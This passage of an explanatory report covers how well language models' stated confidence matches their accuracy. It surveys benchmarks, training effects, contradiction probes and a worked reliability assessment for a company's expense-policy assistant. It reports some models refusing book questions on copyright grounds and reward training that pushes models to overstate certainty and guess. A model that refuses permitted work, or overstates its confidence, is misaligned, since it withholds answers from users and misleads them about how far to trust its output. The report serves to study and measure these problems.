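*ConfidenceBench*, published in July 2026, asked 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each. The questions cover spatial reasoning, exact calculation, the wording of well-known books, and facts a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. The models stated a probability for each answer.

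Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random-guessing baseline of 0.1875, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst at 0.367. It was one of the newest models tested, and it scored worse than Google's previous generation of models.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate model, at 82.7%. Opus matched its Brier score with fewer right answers. Because the score depends on both accuracy and confidence, Opus's confidence values must have been more useful. Opus was slightly underconfident in all four categories. The scores of the OpenAI and Gemini 2.5 models are harder to interpret because these models refused many of the questions about books, mostly on copyright grounds, and the benchmark counted each refusal as a random guess at 25%.

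#### Calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam

Scale Labs publishes a calibration error beside each model's accuracy on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. Like ECE, this measure compares stated confidence with accuracy within groups of answers, but it squares each gap before averaging and then takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. When the exam launched in early 2025, models answered less than 10% of the questions correctly and had calibration errors above 80 percentage points.

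The errors have fallen since then, but a fall can come from better accuracy alone, since a model that always claims 100% confidence has an error equal to its share of wrong answers. The table compares that figure with the published ones, including an August 2025 result from Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard:

| Leaderboard entry | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% confident |
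|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate, August 2025 | 25.3% | 50 | 74.7 |
| Most accurate, autumn 2026 | 54.8% | 39 | 45.2 |
| Second, autumn 2026 | 46.5% | 20 | 53.5 |
| Third, autumn 2026 | 46.4% | 51 | 53.6 |

The leading model's calibration error fell from 50 to 39 in a year, but the newer leader's error is closer to what it would be if the model were always certain of its answers. The second and third entries are almost equally accurate, but one has a calibration error of 20 and the other 51. This shows that better calibration on these questions is possible and that higher accuracy doesn't automatically improve it.

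The choice of questions exaggerates the overconfidence. The organisers accepted a question only if several leading models had failed it, or had done no better than chance on a multiple-choice version. Even a calibrated model is sometimes wrong at 90% confidence, and a test built from questions that models failed will contain a disproportionate number of these errors. Later models share some of the same misconceptions, so the exaggeration probably persists for them. Faulty reference answers also inflate the measured overconfidence, though the maintainers have been correcting them. The calibration errors are therefore a poor estimate of models' overconfidence on everyday questions, although they fairly describe how models do on this exam.

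#### Wrong answers and abstentions on AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. It lets the model decline to answer but doesn't ask how confident it is. The score runs from −100 to 100, rewarding right answers, penalising wrong ones and ignoring abstentions. A score of zero means as many wrong answers as right ones, so answering raises the score on average only when the model has more than a 50% chance of being right.

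Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and gave no full answer to about 9%. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025, the best models scored slightly above 0. The company has since removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most scores, so the improvement is larger than the difference between the two scores.

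Much of the difference may come from knowing more facts. On an earlier 2026 leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, Claude Fable 5.1 had a net score of 43 and an accuracy of 67%. By the same calculation, it answered 24% wrongly and left 9% unanswered. The questions may have changed between the two leaderboards, but these figures are no evidence that the newer model declines more often.

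The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct, including declined and partial answers. Fable 5.2's rate is more than half. Gemini 4 Carbon, at medium reasoning effort, has the lowest rate, 4%, so it almost always declined or gave a partial answer when it didn't give the correct one. But a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, so a low rate doesn't show that a model is a reliable source on subjects such as law. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, 8%. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5, by contrast, ranked first for accuracy but 15th for avoiding wrong answers.

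Results can also rise or fall between versions of one company's models. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions answered from memory. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. The newer version is more willing to answer, which could happen with or without a change in calibration.

#### A test where confidence carried no signal

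*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a case study of errors about authors' ages, examined six frontier models. In five of them, stated confidence either did not predict correctness or tended to be higher for wrong answers. Average confidence differed between the models by large and consistent amounts, so a reader could learn from the numbers which model had answered, but little about whether it was right. The task is narrow, and the same kinds of model gave informative confidence elsewhere, but the result is a reason to test whether confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones on the task at hand.

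### Recall and reasoning

Tao and colleagues found that, across 80 models on the MMLU-Pro benchmark, confidence was more reliable in subjects that depend on reasoning, such as mathematics, than in those that depend on knowledge, such as law and history. *ConfidenceBench* partly supports this finding. Nearly all its models were accurate and well calibrated on calculation, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident about the wording of books.

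A model can check a calculation by repeating it, but it has no similar way to check a half-remembered fact. However, the eleven older models showed the opposite pattern, with overconfidence on logic problems and underconfidence on school science. Difficulty would explain both patterns. Calculation is now easy for most models and recalling the fifth word of a chapter is hard, while for the older models the logic problems were hard and the science was easy. A fair comparison would need recall and reasoning questions of equal difficulty.

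Models made a different error on the questions about unknowable facts. They usually reported 25% confidence, the value for a blind choice among four options, but were right considerably more often. Some of the answers were presumably easier to guess than the question writer intended. The human volunteer got 28% of these questions right.

### How training changes calibration

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The usual training score for this is a proper scoring rule, so it rewards accurate probabilities. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions, please human raters and solve problems. This later stage, called post-training, can make the model's probabilities less well calibrated.

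The best-known evidence is in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI measured the model's calibration on multiple-choice questions, using the probabilities it gave to the option letters. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after it.

A simple case shows how a reward for correct answers can do this. Suppose a model's evidence gives option A a 70% chance of being right and option B 30%. If the model picks A with probability p and earns 1 for a right answer, its expected reward is

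0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

The expected reward is highest when p, the token probability of A, is 1, so training pushes p towards 1 even though A is right only 70% of the time. The reward doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence, so it doesn't correct a claim of 99%.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* summarises a 2026 study by Xie and colleagues, which similarly concludes that training a model to imitate example answers tends to produce calibrated confidence, while several common methods that optimise a reward or a preference produce overconfidence. Human ratings could add to the problem. Michael and colleagues note that if people prefer assured answers, training on their ratings will teach a model to sound sure.

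#### Evidence that post-training can help

Tao and colleagues found the opposite in the Qwen3 family. The post-trained models had lower ECE and higher AUROC than the base models at every size they compared. This held whether confidence was measured from token probabilities, from numbers the model stated, or from its hedging words as scored by a second model. Qwen3's reasoning mode improved these results further. Across representative models, reasoning reduced the share of highly overconfident answers by more than 20%.

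The two results conflict less than they seem to. The GPT-4 comparison used the probability of a single letter, chosen without written reasoning, while Tao and colleagues had the models reason briefly and averaged token confidence over the whole response. Base models have also had little training in following instructions to state their uncertainty, which puts them at a disadvantage on two of that study's three measures. Higher accuracy after post-training could explain some of the fall in ECE, but not the rise in AUROC. Post-training can therefore damage the probabilities a model learned from text while making its reported confidence more useful.

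More reasoning doesn't always improve a model's Brier score. The GPT-5 versions in *ConfidenceBench* share one base model and differ only in reasoning effort. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, were 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard effort and 0.121 at high effort.

DeepSeek-R1 shows that rewarding correctness doesn't always ruin calibration. DeepSeek trained it largely with rewards for right answers, yet its stated confidence on LifeEval was among the best calibrated of the eleven models. The reward did not directly encourage honest probabilities, but it did train the model to reason at length, which on LifeEval includes working out the chances.

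#### Paying for honest confidence

Developers can also reward calibration directly. One design has the model give an answer and a confidence p, then subtracts a Brier penalty from the reward for correctness:

reward = z − (p − z)²

where z is the correctness label, 1 or 0. If the answer has a chance q of being right, the expected reward is

q² − (p − q)²

The second term disappears when p equals q, so the model scores highest when it reports its confidence honestly, as with the Brier score. The first term grows with q, so the model also gains by finding the answer most likely to be right. With the penalty alone, a model could score perfectly by giving an obviously wrong answer with zero confidence.

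*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani et al., 2025) tested this reward on a Qwen model with seven billion parameters. On questions that require combining facts from several documents, ECE was 0.37 after training on correctness alone and 0.03 with the added penalty, at nearly the same accuracy. The reward applies only to the questions used in training, so calibration on other kinds of question depends on how well the model generalizes what it learned.

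### Predicting success on long tasks

All these tests measure a model's confidence in an answer that already exists or takes minutes to produce, but a person who assigns a model days of work needs a forecast of whether it will succeed before the work starts.

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested such forecasts on research mathematics. In August 2026 the researchers asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, half little known and half moderately known, that it had at least a 50% chance of settling in one or two focused sessions. The model gave each a probability of success. Several instances of the model then worked on the problems until 1 September, with access to the web, computing tools and stored files. The researchers had every solution formalised in Lean, a language that lets a computer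 check each step of a proof.

The researchers excluded eight conjectures that had been settled before the forecast, two whose wording allowed a trivial solution, and three that made no clear claim. The model had expected to solve about 54 of the remaining 87 but solved nine.

| Forecast | Conjectures | Average forecast | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 |
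| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The expected calibration error was 0.513. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% for every conjecture would have scored. A constant forecast of 10%, chosen with hindsight, would have scored 0.093.

The study's design explains some of this overconfidence. The model chose problems that it thought it could solve, and a list of the highest estimates will include many that are too high. But selection is unlikely to explain a gap of 51 points, and the attempt went well beyond the one or two sessions that the forecasts assumed. Khaitan and colleagues observed that the model often mistook a plausible first step for most of a proof. It reduced the conjecture with the 90% forecast to a set of inequalities that it could not prove. The study does not cover forecasts below 50%.

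The forecasts still ranked the problems fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.714. Of the 17 conjectures with forecasts of at least 75%, the model solved four, or 24%. Of the other 70, it solved five, or 7%. With only nine successes, the true AUROC could plausibly lie between about 0.5 and 0.9. The successes weren't independent either, since one argument settled two linked problems and another settled three. A mathematician with limited computing time could reasonably start with the conjectures that have the highest forecasts, while expecting most of them to remain open.

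## Whether consistent answers are more likely to be right

Khaitan and colleagues could measure the model's overconfidence because a computer could check its proofs. Many answers allow no such check, and a tester may have only the results of contradiction probes. The argument for treating a good record on those probes as a sign of accuracy runs as follows:

1. True answers never contradict each other.
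2. Wrong answers often contradict another answer from the same model.
3. An answer that passes many probes is therefore more likely to be right.

The first premise is a matter of logic, so the weight falls on the second. Suppose 70% of a model's answers are right, and right answers pass a probe 95% of the time. (The other 5% fail because the model gets the related question wrong.) If w is the share of wrong answers that pass, Bayes' rule gives

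P(right, given a pass) = (0.7 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × w)

When w is 40%, a pass raises the probability that the answer is right from 0.70 to 0.85. When w is 90%, a pass raises it only to 0.71, so the probe is hardly worth running.

More probes help only if they catch different errors. If each probe caught 60% of wrong answers independently of the others, five passes would raise the probability that an answer is right above 0.99. But suppose a third of the wrong answers are settled misconceptions, which pass as often as right answers do, while the rest pass 12.5% of the time. Wrong answers still pass 40% of the time overall, so the first pass still gives 0.85. Further passes remove the unstable errors but not the misconceptions, so the probability cannot exceed 0.7/(0.7 + 0.1) = 0.875 however many probes the answer passes.

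### How often wrong answers pass

The simplest probe is to ask the same question repeatedly. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed runs by 53 students who asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models each question 50 times. The table covers GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. An answer passes if at least 80% of the runs agree on it. The last two columns are approximations derived from Ding's other figures.

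| Model | Majority answer right | Right, given a pass | Right answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 63% | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 61% | 69% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason first | 58% | 72% | 73% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 52% | 83% | 71% |

The largest model agreed with itself most often, but its agreement was the weakest sign that an answer was right. Passing the consistency check raised the chance of a correct answer by only four percentage points. Ding found a similar pattern in a small test of newer models on 48 of the questions. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of them, but 36% of those answers were wrong, compared with 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

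Some of this agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1 kept the same majority answer in every order for only 56% of questions, and GPT-4.1 mini for 35%. Shuffling reveals unstable answers that repeating the question does not. It may also turn right answers into wrong ones, since GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, though both figures are rough because the test had only 48 questions.

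Rewording a question is a harder test of consistency than repeating it, but its value also depends on the model. In a 2023 experiment for *Measuring LLM Self-consistency*, Jacomy and Borra (2024) asked several models for the birth dates of 128 people, using 32 wordings for each person. GPT-4 was right 54.4% of the time overall and 90.8% of the time when all 32 answers matched. Falcon-7B, a small open model, gave 32 matching answers for 20 people and was right about one of them.

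The models were also more consistent about people whose Wikipedia pages had more views. Consistency may therefore partly show that a question is easy, which is useful only to someone who doesn't already know that. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), a study of models that carry out tasks in several steps, supports this reading. All four models in the study were right more often on tasks where they took nearly the same steps each time, but on the 36 hardest tasks the pattern reversed for three of the four.

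#### Errors that never vary

Larger models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones are harder to catch by checking consistency. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all repeat it. As Qwen and Llama models got larger, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a growing share of all errors, which weakens the second premise as models improve.

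Semantic entropy, which measures how far repeated answers differ in meaning, separated right answers from varying errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. For self-consistent errors, its AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54, about as good as guessing or worse. This is partly by definition, since Tan and colleagues selected these errors for their lack of variation. But other methods, including P(True) and readouts of the models' activations, also did worse on self-consistent errors than on varying ones.

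A tester could ask a second model instead. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. In Ding, however, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both missed 14 of the questions they shared, and they chose the same wrong option on ten of these, about twice as often as their general preferences among the letters would predict. The two results are compatible, because the second counts only questions that both models got wrong. A second model will catch many errors, but when both models are wrong, they may well agree. Faulty reference answers could also account for some of the shared errors.

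### Adding context that should not matter

If repetition lets a model fall into the same wrong answer each time, a small disturbance might dislodge it. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, put a sentence on the same topic, with no bearing on the answer, in front of each question. A question about which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, for instance, followed a remark that artists can release an EP in any year. They collected 30 answers to the original question and 30 to versions with added context, then compared the two sets:

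cross-contextual consistency = 1 − distance between the two distributions of answers

The distance runs from 0 to 1, so a score of 1 means the added context made no difference. Wu and colleagues compared this score with agreement among repeated answers, agreement across paraphrases, and the model's stated confidence. The table gives the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones, averaged over 16 models.

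| Questions | Added context | Repetition | Paraphrase | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic word problems) | 0.917 | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.532 |
| FActScore (long factual texts) | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.496 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.847 | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.528 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.823 | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.490 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.722 | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.542 |
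| MMLU (high school statistics) | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.496 |

Added context did best on all six sets, but its lead over plain repetition was only 0.015 to 0.079. The choice of questions made a much larger difference, and on statistics no method did much better than chance.

Stable misconceptions probably explain much of the poor result on statistics. Wu and colleagues sorted the questions by average accuracy and average consistency, and found a sizeable group of statistics questions that models answered consistently but wrongly. A high consistency score does not help the user on these questions. Wu and colleagues suggest that some statistical concepts lead many models to make the same mistake.

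The new score was also better calibrated when treated as a probability. Its ECE on SimpleQA was 0.166, compared with 0.393 for repetition and 0.778 for stated confidence. However, the size of the scores depends partly on how the researchers scaled the distance, so AUROC is a safer basis for comparison.

If a model splits its answers evenly between two cities both with and without the added context, the formula gives it a score of 1 because the split hasn't changed, even though at most half its answers are right. A tester should therefore look at how much the answers vary within each set as well as at the difference between the sets.

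### Combining consistency with confidence

Measuring agreement across rewordings ignores how strongly the model favoured each answer. Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, tested scores that include this. They used 7,731 facts, such as where a person died, and inserted each possible answer into a sentence. They took the answer that made the most probable sentence as the model's answer, and that sentence's share of the total probability as its confidence. They repeated this with five wordings of each sentence.

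Suppose a model chooses Afghanistan in four wordings, with confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and Iran in the fifth. Simple agreement gives Afghanistan 4/5 = 0.8. Kissling and colleagues' average counts the fifth wording as zero:

(0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.6 + 0) / 5 = 0.6

This average had the best Brier score for every model tested. For Qwen3.5-9B it scored 0.095, compared with 0.153 for simple agreement and 0.155 for the confidence from a single wording. Its calibration error, measured with bins of equal size, was 0.034, compared with 0.114 for a single wording.

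The comparison with a single wording isn't entirely fair. When the wordings produced different answers, the researchers kept the answer with the lowest confidence, so the two methods sometimes scored different answers. If that choice lowered accuracy, it could also have made a low Brier score easier to get. The gap between the average and simple agreement is better evidence that consistency and confidence each add information. The models had at most 12 billion parameters and chose from a fixed list of answers, so the calibration figures may not apply to open-ended questions.

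### Do more consistent models make better forecasts?

A tester may also want to choose between models before the outcomes of their forecasts are known. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) studied whether consistency could guide that choice. They tested eight models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, with and without step-by-step reasoning. The questions were about events in mid-2024, after the models' training data ended, so the researchers could compare each model's consistency with its Brier score.

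They measured inconsistency by the profit available from a trader's bets, as Andrews and Sarkar later did, but with a logarithmic payment. Moving the price of an event from p to p′ earns ln(p′/p) if the event happens and ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. For a claim with probability p and its denial with probability q, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

For 0.7 and 0.6 this is −2 ln(√0.28 + √0.18) = 0.095. Paleka and colleagues counted a profit of 0.01 or more as a failure, which is about what 0.5 and 0.6 produce. Errors of the same size produce a larger profit near 0 or 1. The sum of 0.89 and 0.01 differs from 1 by 0.1, as does the sum of 0.5 and 0.6, but the first pair yields almost six times the profit. This suits forecasts, since the difference between a 1% and an 11% risk often matters more than the difference between 50% and 60%.

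The table shows how strongly violations of each of the ten rules correlated with worse Brier scores. One set of questions came from the forecasting sites Manifold and Metaculus, and a language model wrote the other set from news articles.

| Rule | What the probabilities must satisfy | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | A and not-A add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
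| Paraphrase | A equals A reworded | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, A is no more likely than B | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And | "A and B" lies within the limits that A and B set | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | "A or B" lies within the limits that A and B set | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| And with or | A plus B equals "A or B" plus "A and B" | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| But | "A or B" equals A plus "B but not A" | 0.20 | 0.63 |
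| Conditional | A times "B if A" equals "A and B" | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chain of conditionals | A times "B if A" times "C if A and B" equals "A, B and C" | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | A equals the weighted average of "A if B" and "A if not B" | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Consistency on the conditional rules correlated most strongly with accuracy on both sets of questions. Consistency on negation, the most familiar rule, correlated moderately with accuracy on one set, but on the other, the more consistent models tended to be less accurate. With so few models, many of the smaller correlations could be due to chance.

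The conditional rules may succeed because a model can't satisfy them by hedging. Rules that it can satisfy this way let too many poor forecasts through. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes seven of the rules, including negation, paraphrase and expected evidence. The forecaster fails only the "but" rule and the two conditional rules, where 0.5 times 0.5 gives 0.25 instead of the 0.5 they would answer.

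#### What later studies found

Later studies mostly found the same relation, but it weakens or reverses among weak models. Andrews and Sarkar found a rank correlation of 0.91 between coherence and accuracy across their 15 models. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.88 between accuracy on logic problems and consistency when the subject matter changed. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compared accuracy with consistency across paraphrases and found a correlation of 0.79 for larger models but −0.51 for smaller ones. A weak model can be very consistent because it repeats the same wrong answer. Paleka and colleagues left out any forecaster with a Brier score worse than 0.25, so their sample included few such models.

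Consistency is also uninformative when every model has it. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most models did very well on two basic rules for forecasts, so their scores on those rules hardly distinguished good forecasters from bad ones. Harder probes can still reveal differences that accuracy misses. GPT-5.4 was no more accurate than GPT-5.4-mini on Gu and Chen's original questions, but it answered all five versions correctly for 86.6% of the questions, compared with 60.3% for the smaller model.

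#### Is general ability behind both?

A more capable model might be both more consistent and more accurate, without one causing the other. Paleka and colleagues accept that this explains part of their result. They also correlated the Brier scores with the models' error rates on college-level questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style test. The correlations were 0.55 for the forecasting sites and 0.38 for the news questions, only slightly below the correlations for all ten consistency rules together. The first conditional rule correlated with the Brier scores much more strongly than MMLU did on both sets. Picking the best of ten rules after seeing the results overstates how good it is, but this rule's success on both sets makes pure luck less likely.

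Someone choosing among unfamiliar models may not need to know why consistency and accuracy are linked, since consistency can indicate accuracy without causing it. The reason matters when two models are equally able, or when a developer has made one of them more consistent, because a difference in consistency may then not reflect a difference in ability.

#### Consistent but detached from the facts

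Even a perfect score on every rule would not establish accuracy. A forecaster who is certain of one detailed but false future would pass every contradiction probe, as would the always-wrong model described earlier.

Paleka and colleagues expect that a model would struggle to satisfy many different consistency rules without a consistent picture of the world. This supports using varied probes, because if a model has learned facts separately, a false one is unlikely to fit with its answers to all the probes. But the imagined forecaster also has a consistent picture, so consistency alone doesn't show that a picture is true. Whether models' pictures tend to be true depends on how they learn, and a tester needs some answers labelled as correct or incorrect to find out.

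### Making a model more consistent

If consistency caused accuracy, enforcing it should improve forecasts. Paleka and colleagues tried this with a program that asked GPT-4o-mini a question and some related ones, worked out the consistent probabilities that a trader would bet on, and returned the adjusted answer to the original question. They enforced various combinations of the negation, paraphrase and expected evidence rules. The forecasts became more consistent on the enforced rules, but neither their consistency on other rules nor their accuracy reliably improved.

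Adjusting a model's probabilities to remove an inconsistency is guaranteed to reduce their combined error, but it can make an individual probability less accurate. Suppose a model gives a claim 0.7 and its denial 0.6, and an adjustment changes these to 0.55 and 0.45. The sum of the two squared errors falls by 0.045 whether or not the claim is true. If the claim is true, however, the squared error on the claim itself rises from 0.09 to about 0.20, while the error on its denial falls by more. A user who asked only about the claim then gets a worse forecast. The adjustment also adds no information about the world, so it cannot correct an error that both answers share.

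The experiment used one small model and a few combinations of rules, so it doesn't show that enforcing consistency never helps. Training studies have had mixed results:

- *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) used four methods to train five models to resist flattery and attempts to get around their safety rules. Their accuracy on arithmetic, common sense and factual questions hardly changed.
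- *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) presents ways to repair inconsistent answers about time and space, but its authors found no effective method that also kept the answers true to the facts.
- *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance* (2025) trained models on paraphrases from one set of questions. Their consistency on three other sets improved clearly with standard fine-tuning, but not with LoRA, a cheaper method that trains a small number of added weights.
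- *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) rewarded a model only for agreement across paraphrases, and its accuracy on trivia questions rose.

The last result may be due to outside evidence. The system looked up documents before answering, and different paraphrases could bring up different documents, so rewarding agreement would favour claims that several documents supported. This explanation doesn't apply to most models answering from memory.

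Training for accuracy seems to improve consistency more reliably than training for consistency improves accuracy. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 52,000 questions drawn from news stories. They rewarded right answers and honest probabilities, but not consistency. The model's long-range forecasts became more consistent on most of Paleka and colleagues' rules, though not on negation. This is what we would expect from the first premise of the argument, because a model that moves closer to the truth on every question has less room to contradict itself.

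Models can also agree more often without becoming more accurate. In *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026), researchers trained two small models on medical calculations and gave their written reasoning to five other models. After the training, the five agreed with each other more often about the answers, but their accuracy did not improve with reasoning from one of the two trained models.

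A developer who trains a model on a known set of probes may therefore destroy their value as evidence. In the opening example, if training raises the share of wrong answers that pass from 40% to 90% without correcting any of them, an answer that passes has a 71% chance of being right, down from 85%, even though the model's record on the probes has improved. Paleka and colleagues suggest having an adversary write new probes that the model seems likely to fail. Testers can also keep some rules out of training and compare the model's results on those with its results on the rules it was trained on.

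## Turning the checks into a reliability assessment

Probes kept out of training show how often a model's answers conflict, but not whether people should rely on those answers. That depends on what the model is for, which questions people will ask it and how much harm a wrong answer could do. A model is reliable for a particular use if it answers the relevant questions correctly often enough for the benefits to outweigh the harm from its errors.

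Suppose a company wants a model to answer employees' yes-or-no questions about its expense policy. A right answer saves an accountant 5 minutes, and a wrong one takes 20 minutes to correct. If the model declines to answer, the accountant answers as before. The relevant questions are the ones employees will ask over the coming year, including hurried and badly worded ones. Success on a law exam, or on tidy questions written by the finance department, would be weak evidence that the model can answer them reliably.

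### The assessment step by step

1. Draw questions at random from real requests, and set some aside for a final test.
2. Ask the model every remaining question and its negation in separate sessions, and record its answers and confidence.
3. Have accountants label a random subset without seeing the model's answers.
4. Compare the model's confidence with the labels and fit a correction.
5. Use the cost of an error to set the confidence below which the model should decline.
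6. Fix the model version, prompt, correction and threshold, and run the final test once.
7. After launch, label a small random sample of live answers every month, and repeat the assessment whenever the model, prompt or policy changes.

In the second step, the tester should also turn off any feature that lets the model remember earlier chats. *A Black-Box Procedure for LLM Confidence in Critical Applications* reports that memory was left on at first and made repeated answers artificially consistent. In the third step, the accountants can also label extra conflicting pairs to see what went wrong, but the tester should leave these out of the averages because they contain more errors than ordinary questions.

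### What contradictions alone can bound

Suppose the tester asks 200 questions and their negations, and 30 pairs of answers conflict. Each conflicting pair contains exactly one wrong answer, so at least 30 of the 400 answers (7.5%) are wrong. In each of the other 170 pairs, both answers are right or both are wrong. If both are wrong in all 170 pairs, 30 + 340 = 370 answers (92.5%) are wrong. In general, if a share c of the pairs conflict, the error rate lies between c/2 and 1 − c/2.

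These limits apply to the 400 answers collected. Across all the questions employees might ask, the conflict rate could plausibly be between 11% and 21%, so the lower limit on the error rate falls to about 5%.

However, employees will ask each question in only one form, and all 30 known errors could be in answers to the negated versions. The contradictions alone therefore don't limit the error rate that matters to the company, because the 200 answers to the original questions could all be right or all be wrong.

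A clean result has similar limits. If the true conflict rate were p, the chance of seeing no conflicts in 300 independent pairs would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the conflict rate is below about 1%. But the model could still be wrong about both questions in every pair. And if the pairs come from 30 documents, and all the pairs from one document pass or fail together, the tester has only 30 independent observations, and the 95% upper bound rises to about 9.5%.

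### How labels narrow the range

Labelling one answer in a consistent pair also determines the label of the other. Suppose the accountants label 50 of the 170 consistent pairs, chosen at random, and find that the model is wrong in four, or 8%. Then about 14 of the 170 pairs are probably wrong, which adds about 27 errors to the 30 already known. The estimated error rate is 14%, and the plausible range narrows from 7.5–92.5% to about 10–24%.

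Labelling the conflicting pairs doesn't change this estimate, because each is known to contain one error. It does show how many of those errors are in the original answers. If the original answer is wrong in 12 of the 30 conflicting pairs, about 26 of the 200 original answers are wrong, or 13%.

### When the model should answer

Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −L. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns p − (1 − p)L on average. This is positive when

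p > L/(1 + L)

If we call the right-hand side t and solve for L, we get L = t/(1 − t). A penalty of 1 corresponds to a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 to 75% and a penalty of 9 to 90%. The company loses four times as much from a wrong answer as it gains from a right one, so its threshold is 80%. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses the same penalty of 4 to grade commercial products that answer questions from a company's documents.

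Abstaining can also carry a penalty. If a right answer gains V, an error loses C and an abstention loses A, the model should answer when p, the probability that its answer is right, exceeds (C − A)/(V + C). With V = 1 and C = 9, the threshold is 90% if A = 0 and 80% if A = 1.

Suppose that in the final test, the model answers 150 of 200 new questions and gets 15 wrong. Its net score is 135 − 4 × 15 = 75 points, which is worth 375 minutes of the accountants' time. The true error rate among answered questions is probably between 6% and 16%, below the 20% at which the expected gain from answering falls to zero. But the model could still be losing points on answers near the confidence threshold. If 20 of the answers had confidence between 80% and 85%, and eight of those were wrong, that group lowered the score by 20 points. A threshold of 85% would have produced a higher score on this test, but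 the tester would need new questions to confirm the improvement.

### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most benchmarks in effect set the threshold at zero. Under right-or-wrong grading, a wrong answer scores no lower than an abstention, so even a guess with a 1% chance of success raises the expected score. A model that always guesses when unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical one that admits doubt. Of ten popular benchmarks listed in the paper, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave at most partial credit.

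Kalai and colleagues argue that models' errors begin in pretraining. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one that it hasn't learned. The share of facts that appear only once in the training text indicates how many don't appear at all. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. Later training could teach the model to decline such questions, but developers choose models and methods partly by benchmark scores, which reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for wrong answers and the confidence threshold for answering in each question's instructions, and doing so in the main benchmarks instead of adding specialised tests.

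A 2026 follow-up, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, put 4,326 factual questions to four models. It also tested a simple consistency check, in which the model answered twice, judged whether the two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The table shows the results when the prompt did not mention scoring. The net score is the share right minus the share wrong.

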